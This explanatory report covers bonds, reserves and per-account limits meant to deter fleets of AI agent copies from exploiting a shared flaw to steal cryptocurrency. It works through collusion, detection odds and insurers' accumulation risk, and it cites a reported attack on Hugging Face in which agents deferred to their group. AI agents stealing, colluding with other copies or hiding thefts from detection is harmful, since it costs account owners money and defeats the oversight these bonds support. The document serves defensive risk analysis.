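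Distinct labels, such as copy numbers, assigned regions or different sections of a list, matter if the copies also have a rule that connects the labels to targets. An insurer can test whether 50 copies divide up a list of 200 dummy accounts by having each copy choose four accounts before it sees the others' choices. Random choice would cover about 127 accounts. A total close to 200 means the copies have found a way to divide the list, and a total far below 127 means they are choosing alike.

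The last sign is a common payoff. Copies credited with the group's total have a reason to help one another even if they have different owners. Training can have a similar effect. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to assist other agents played an important part in making them defer to the group during the attack on Hugging Face. The insurer may therefore be unable to tell from the instructions alone whose gains a copy will pursue, and should also test whether the copy gives up its own task when another copy asks for help.

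## Setting collateral and reserves from the estimate

An insurer or regulator has to set a *reserve* for victims and a *bond* that an operator forfeits if its copy is caught defecting (here, using the exploit). Saturation reduces only the reserve, which depends on what all the copies could do together. The bond has to outweigh what that one copy stands to gain.

The reserve can be close to the total amount available to steal. The 200 accounts hold $2 million, and each owner of an emptied account spends $3,000 on repairs, so $2.6 million covers all the owners even if 1,000 copies attack. Adding up the copies' thefts as if each copy had separate targets would give $40 million, before repairs.

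To deter the first copy from defecting, the bond has to cover the $40,000 that copy could take while every account is full. The average take when 1,000 copies share the pool is $2,000, but it falls that low only after all 1,000 have defected. If the bond were set at $2,000, the first copy would still keep $38,000 after losing it.

That figure holds only if the copy stops after four accounts. If it can keep going, the lone gain includes everything it takes before somebody stops it. In the earlier example where thefts eventually raise an alarm, a lone copy takes about $220,000 over three weeks, so the bond would have to be that large.

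A bond equal to the average lone gain is also too small when copies can see which targets are rich. Two of the 19 flaws in the newer SCONE-bench contracts were worth about $4.2 million together, so the richer one was worth at least about $2.1 million. A bond equal to the average of all 19, about $242,000, would still leave a profit of at least $1.8 million on that flaw.

### When the bond is too small

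Suppose the bond is $20,000, somebody catches every copy that defects, and running costs are negligible. If the copies choose accounts at random, *n* of them take an average total of

$2 million × (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

Copies with separate owners keep defecting as long as the average take exceeds the bond. They stop when

$2 million × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) ÷ *n* = $20,000,

which happens at about 80 copies. Together they take about $1.6 million and forfeit almost exactly the same amount. This is the same reasoning as for fishing boats under open access, with the bond in place of the cost of fishing.

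A single owner compares what the next copy would add with the $20,000 it would forfeit. After *n* copies have defected, the next one adds $40,000 × 0.98ⁿ. The 35th copy adds $20,126 and the 36th would add $19,723, so the owner stops at 35. Those copies take $1.01 million and forfeit $0.70 million, for a profit of $0.31 million.

| Bond per copy | Separate owners: copies that defect | Separate owners: total take | Single owner: copies that defect | Single owner: total take |
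|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | About 1,000 | $2 million | 149 | $1.90 million |
| $20,000 | 80 | $1.60 million | 35 | $1.01 million |
| $30,000 | 31 | $0.93 million | 15 | $0.52 million |
| $40,000 | None | $0 | None | $0 |

At exactly $40,000 the first copy would break even, so a real bond should be slightly higher.

The single owner can do better than the table suggests by dividing the list of accounts among the copies. Each of 50 copies then takes $40,000 and forfeits $20,000, and the owner empties the whole pool for a profit of $1 million. All 50 thefts would stay profitable with any bond below $40,000. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025) contains a similar result for networks whose operators post collateral. If an attack on a symmetric network is profitable, there is also a cheaper, better-organised attack with the same prize. A test of a bond should therefore use the cheapest attack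 an owner could organise.

Forfeited bonds can help pay victims, but they are an unreliable substitute for the reserve. When 80 separate copies defect, the victims lose about $2.08 million including repairs, and the bonds cover $1.6 million. When one owner divides the list, the victims lose $2.6 million and the bonds cover $1 million. If the thieves are outsiders who never posted a bond, the bonds cover nothing. A reserve of the full $2.6 million is safer unless every copy that could use the exploit has posted a bond.

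### When a copy may escape detection

A copy that expects to be caught half the time expects to lose only half its bond on average. The required bond is therefore the gain from defecting alone divided by the chance of detection, or $40,000 ÷ 0.5 = $80,000. A $20,000 bond would have the same effect as a certain loss of $10,000, and about 196 separately owned copies would defect and take $1.96 million in total.

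The relevant probability is that somebody links a theft to a particular bonded copy and collects the bond. Account owners usually notice missing money, but they may never learn who took it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains why cryptocurrency thefts are especially hard to trace and undo. Addresses need not reveal a real identity, services called mixers hide where money came from, and nobody can ordinarily reverse a transfer. Thieves can also choose exchanges and tokens whose operators are less likely to freeze stolen funds.

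Collateral posted in advance solves part of this problem, because nobody has to find the operator to collect it. But the operator can still steal from an address with no visible connection to the bonded copy.

If a copy that was caught also had to return the money, a $40,000 bond would be enough at a detection chance of one half, because the copy would be equally likely to gain or lose $40,000. But blockchain transfers are hard to reverse, so an insurer should not count on recovering the money.

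*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of AI agents, also allows for agents that forfeit only part of their collateral. Its minimum is

profit from defecting ÷ (chance of detection × share of the collateral forfeited).

In its default set-up, three agents perform the same task and compare results. They detect a manipulation if most of them are honest and at least one honest agent notices it. For a profit of $100,000, a detection chance of 80.5 percent and forfeiture of about a third of the bond, the minimum bond is $376,259. If the three agents always judge alike, as copies of one model might, the detection chance falls to 48 percent and the minimum rises to $631,145. For a lone gain of $40,000, the minimums are about $151,000 and $252,000.

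Even the higher figure may be too low for identical copies. The calculation assumes that each of the three agents has an independent 12 percent chance of being willing to collude, so two or more would collude only about 4 percent of the time. If copies make the same choice, all three collude 12 percent of the time. A group that knows it holds the majority also faces no risk of detection, so a bond based on the average group would not deter it. *AgentCity* acknowledges that no finite collateral deters an attack that nobody can detect. Its probabilities are assumptions, and the detection rates of real agents could differ considerably.

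Some copies may not respond to money. Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg (2026), in *Adversarial Procurement in Blockchains*, design payments for a network that buys computations from strangers. They want participants to profit from following the rules, but they judge each design by the damage done if some participants ignore profit and cause as much harm as they can. A reserve should also be tested against the most damage that copies could do if they ignored profit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying mainly to learn about a scoring system, so a bond would have affected them only if it led their operator to control them better.

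### One bond per copy or one for the fleet

If 1,000 copies each post $40,000, the total collateral is $40 million. This naive sum greatly overstates what the copies can steal, but it is the right total when each copy needs its own deterrent, since any of them could be the first to defect.

That is a lot of idle money to protect a $2 million pool. If operators could earn 5 percent a year on it elsewhere, the bonds would cost them $2 million a year, as much as the pool contains. If the chance of detection were one half, the bonds would cost them $4 million a year.

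Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study this cost in a model of an AI agent that can keep its customers' trust or run off with their money. The agent posts collateral in proportion to the business it handles. Comparing only the current period's profits, they derive a threshold for the collateral as a share of that business:

(share it can steal − honest fee − cost of starting again) ÷ (1 − cost of holding collateral).

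The cost of starting again is measured as a share of the largest volume of business the agent can attract. In the main numerical example, the agent can steal 70 percent, earns a 6 percent fee and pays 5 percent to start again. If holding collateral costs 2.5 percent of its value, the threshold is about 61 percent.

Higher collateral also gives an honest agent less reason to invest in good service, so Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest amount that prevents theft. They suggest using collateral that earns interest to reduce the cost. A good reputation can't always replace collateral, because customers entrust more money to a trusted agent, which gives it more to steal. An agent that can easily start again under a new name also has less to lose by ruining its reputation.

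The 61 percent rule suits theft from an agent's own customers better than it suits an exploit. An agent that handles $5,000 of business would post a bond of about $3,000, but an exploit may let it take $40,000 from accounts that nobody entrusted to it. The bond therefore has to be based on how much money the agent can reach.

When one operator owns all the copies, a single bond for the fleet ties up much less money. It needs to be only

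the smaller of *n* × *g* and *V*, divided by the chance of detection.

If detection is certain, the total collateral required is $400,000 for 10 copies and $2 million for 50 or more. If the chance of detection is one half, the total for 1,000 copies is $4 million instead of $80 million.

A fleet bond that is too small can encourage a larger attack. Suppose the operator loses a $1 million bond if any copy defects. An attack by 10 copies would lose money, but 50 copies that divide the list would take $2 million, for a profit of $1 million, because thefts cost nothing more once the bond is gone. A better rule would deduct the amount stolen divided by the chance of detection, so that each additional stolen dollar costs the operator at least a dollar on average. An operator also wouldn't lose a whole $2 million bond because one faulty copy emptied one account.

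Copies with different owners should not share a bond in this way. If 1,000 owners contribute equally to a $2 million bond, each has only $2,000 at stake and can still gain $40,000. *AgentCity* lets agents pool collateral and share the risk of forfeiture, which makes it easier to take part but weakens the deterrent.

A penalty could also rise with the number of defectors, which suits attacks that need many participants. With the 200 accounts, however, a lone offender would gain the most and face the lowest penalty.

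### Attack cost and attack profit in staking networks

Proof-of-stake blockchains rely on a similar comparison. Participants called validators post collateral, or stake, and lose it if they break the rules. A network is secure in this sense if attackers would lose more in stake than they would gain from the attack. In a typical design, attackers need at least a third of all the stake to approve conflicting transactions, so the comparison is between the value of that third and the profit from the attack.

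An exploit doesn't require such a coalition, so the total collateral posted by 1,000 copies is irrelevant if one copy can take $40,000 while risking only $2,000.

Restaking lets validators use the same stake to secure several services at once. *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) shows why checking each service separately is not enough. In one example, three validators with one unit of stake each can attack four services worth one unit of profit each, gaining four units while losing three.

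A bond can fail in the same way if several marketplaces accept it. A copy that posts a single $40,000 bond and could steal $40,000 on each of four marketplaces would gain $160,000 and lose only the bond. If all four marketplaces lead to the same accounts, the combined gain cannot exceed what those accounts hold. Otherwise, the bond has to cover the sum of the gains.

Durvasula and Roughgarden also calculate how much extra stake protects a network when some of it suddenly disappears, for example through a software error. If the stake exceeds the profit from every possible attack by at least a fraction γ, and a fraction ψ of all stake disappears, the total loss, including any later attacks, is at most

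(1 + 1 ÷ γ) × ψ.

With a 10 percent margin, a sudden loss of 0.1 percent can grow to at most 1.1 percent. A 50 percent margin would limit the total loss to 0.3 percent. These limits account for chains of attacks, in which validators who lose their stake leave other services easier to attack. A bonded fleet has a simpler version of this problem, since a bond forfeited after one theft no longer deters the next. The operator should have to replace the bond before its copies resume work.

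These guarantees depend on knowing the profit from an attack. Durvasula and Roughgarden take that profit as given and say that developing tools to estimate it is an important open problem. An estimate of the total take could provide this figure for an exploit, but a 10 percent margin would probably be too small, since one flaw in the October 2025 search had been worth more than seven times as much a few months earlier.

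The value of the collateral can change too. *Economic Security of Multiple Shared Security Protocols* (2025) models a service backed by stakes in different assets, such as Ether and bitcoin. If a $40,000 bond in Ether loses half its value while the accounts still hold $10,000 each, the first theft becomes profitable by $20,000.

Stake can instead protect each target separately. *Intercloud* (2026), a proposed decentralised network, divides its activity into streams and requires the stake behind each stream to be at least equal to the stream's value. An attacker must bribe more than two-thirds of a stream's members, which costs more than two-thirds of the stream's value, or more than about $6,667 for a stream worth $10,000. If the attacker could take the full $10,000, the stake would have to be at least $15,000 to make the attack unprofitable.

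### Limits on each target

Limiting what an account can lose reduces both the bond and the reserve. If no more than $1,000 can leave an account until its owner confirms the payment by telephone, the pool falls to $200,000 and the gain to a copy that defects alone falls to $4,000. A $4,000 bond is then enough if every defecting copy is caught, or $8,000 if half of them escape. The reserve falls from $2.6 million to $800,000, of which $600,000 is for repair costs that the limit doesn't reduce.

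The limit has to apply to all copies together. If each copy may take $1,000 from an account, ten copies can empty it, and 500 copies that divide the work can take the whole $2 million. A per-copy limit therefore reduces the bond but not the reserve. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes budget ceilings that depend on how reliable an agent has proved in tests, possibly backed by bonds of computing power or by payments held until someone has checked the work. These ceilings restrict a single agent, so a large fleet also needs a combined ceiling.

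Under a daily limit, the most an account can lose is the limit times the number of days it takes to stop the exploit. An account with a limit of $1,000 a day can lose $10,000 if the response takes ten days. The limit must be enforced outside the flawed software, or the exploit may bypass it.

Limits also reduce losses from mistakes, which no bond can deter. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have prevented nearly all of that loss. But limits delay legitimate large payments, so owners who often make such payments may prefer to pay for a larger reserve.

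### When one flaw affects many policyholders

Insurers call the risk that one cause will produce many claims at once accumulation risk. Suppose an insurer covers all 200 account owners for $13,000 each, including repairs, and each owner has a 5 percent chance of a theft each year. The expected cost is $130,000 a year. If the thefts are independent, there will usually be about ten claims a year, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If they all depend on one shared flaw, one year in 20 on average will bring 200 claims, costing $2.6 million, and the other years will bring none. The average annual cost is the same in both cases, but a reserve of $260,000, enough for 20 claims, would cover only a tenth of the claims in a year when the shared flaw is exploited.

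The insurance pool in *AgentCity* shows how a calculation based on averages can miss losses that share a cause. The pool collects $100 from each $10,000 job. With one job in 20 causing a $500 loss, it collects $2,000 for every $500 in expected claims. But if one flaw in a shared model spoiled all 20 jobs, the claims would total $10,000.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes accumulation risk from AI as still low, or manageable by excluding some losses from policies, but predicts that it will grow quickly as firms come to depend on a few model providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, as saying that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one client but cannot easily price many linked losses from a failure at an AI provider. The paper's closest comparison for such a failure is an attack on widely used software,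 such as the 2020 SolarWinds compromise.

An insurer can limit its own loss by treating all claims from one flaw as a single event and capping the total payment. With a cap of $1 million, the account owners would bear the other $1.6 million. If the insurer excluded the event, they would bear the full $2.6 million. Neither measure reduces the harm, so a regulator who sees a low insured loss should check who pays the rest.

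An insurer also has to ask whether the copies are the attackers or the targets, because extra targets add money to the pool, while extra attackers only share what is already there. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) considers fleets of financial agents that share a model and its weaknesses. In one version of its theory, the amount an attacker can gain grows in proportion to the fleet while the cost of the attack stays the same. If 1,000 copies each manage $40,000 for a different customer and one flaw exposes them all, the pool is $40 million.

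Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention, not monitoring, can remove the danger of irreversible losses. This follows partly from their assumption that a review cannot stop the irreversible action in time, and their numbers are only illustrative. The conclusion fits transfers that nobody can reverse much better than payments that a bank may still recall. When stolen money disappears within minutes, the conclusion supports limits on each target over larger bonds.

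### Checking somebody else's figure

The most useful thing to request is the calculation behind the figure, including the date of the pool and the assumed number of targets. The table lists common mistakes and the direction of the error each one causes.

| Mistake | Example | Resulting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying a benchmark total by the number of copies | $4.6 million × 1,000 = $4.6 billion | Too high |
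| Treating a non-rival gain as if it ran out | Counting one $5,000 sale of a price list when 100 copies can sell it to different firms for $500,000 | Too low |
| Using an old pool value | $2,500 for a flaw that could yield $19,000 at another time | Too low if the pool has grown, too high if it has shrunk |
| Subtracting racing costs from victims' losses | $2.6 million − $1.9 million = $0.7 million | Too low |
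| Using a steady harvest for a sudden surge | $320,000 a month when a surge can take $2.05 million | Too low |
| Basing a bond on the crowded share | $2,000 instead of $40,000 | Too low |
| Assuming certain detection | A bond of $40,000 when half of the defecting copies escape | Too low |

Most of these mistakes make the figure too low, which is the more dangerous error for an upper bound. They can also cancel out. Someone might start with the naive sum of $40 million, subtract 95 percent for overlap and get $2 million, which matches the pool only by coincidence. If the number of accounts doubled to 400, the same method would still give $2 million, although the copies could take $4 million.

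A simple way to test the estimate is to change one input and check that the result changes as it should. A reserve for a rival gain should hardly change if an already large number of copies doubles, but it should double if every account balance doubles. If the person who made the estimate cannot repeat it with new inputs, nobody can update it when balances change or a better model appears.

### Which input matters most

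The first row of the next table uses 200 accounts of $10,000 each, copies that choose at random, and a detection chance of one half. Each later row changes one input. The amounts taken exclude repairs and apply only if the copies defect.

| Case | Most that copies can take | Expected take of 50 copies | Bond needed per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2 million | $1.27 million | $80,000 |
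| $20,000 in each account | $4 million | $2.54 million | $160,000 |
| 400 accounts | $4 million | $1.58 million | $80,000 |
| Copies divide the list | $2 million | $2 million | $80,000 |
| 60 percent of copies pick the same four accounts | $2 million | $0.69 million | $80,000 |
| Certain detection | $2 million | $1.27 million | $40,000 |
| Detection one time in ten | $2 million | $1.27 million | $400,000 |

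The size of the pool affects the reserve most, because the part of the reserve that covers thefts rises in proportion to it. Overlap changes the expected take of 50 copies by a factor of nearly three, but 1,000 copies are expected to take close to $2 million in all three cases. An insurer planning for a large fleet should therefore put more effort into checking balances than into measuring overlap.

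The chance of detection matters most for the bond. Balances can also change the bond, as the second row shows, but anyone can look them up on a blockchain. The chance of detection is harder to estimate because undetected thefts are hard to count. The same error in that estimate also changes the bond more when detection is less likely. Mistaking a 90 percent chance for 80 percent changes the required bond by about $5,600, while mistaking 20 percent for 10 percent changes it by $200,000.

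If the chance of detection is one in ten, 1,000 separately owned copies would have to post $400 million in collateral to protect a $2 million pool. Few operators would agree to that, and limiting withdrawals or repairing the flaw would almost certainly cost less.
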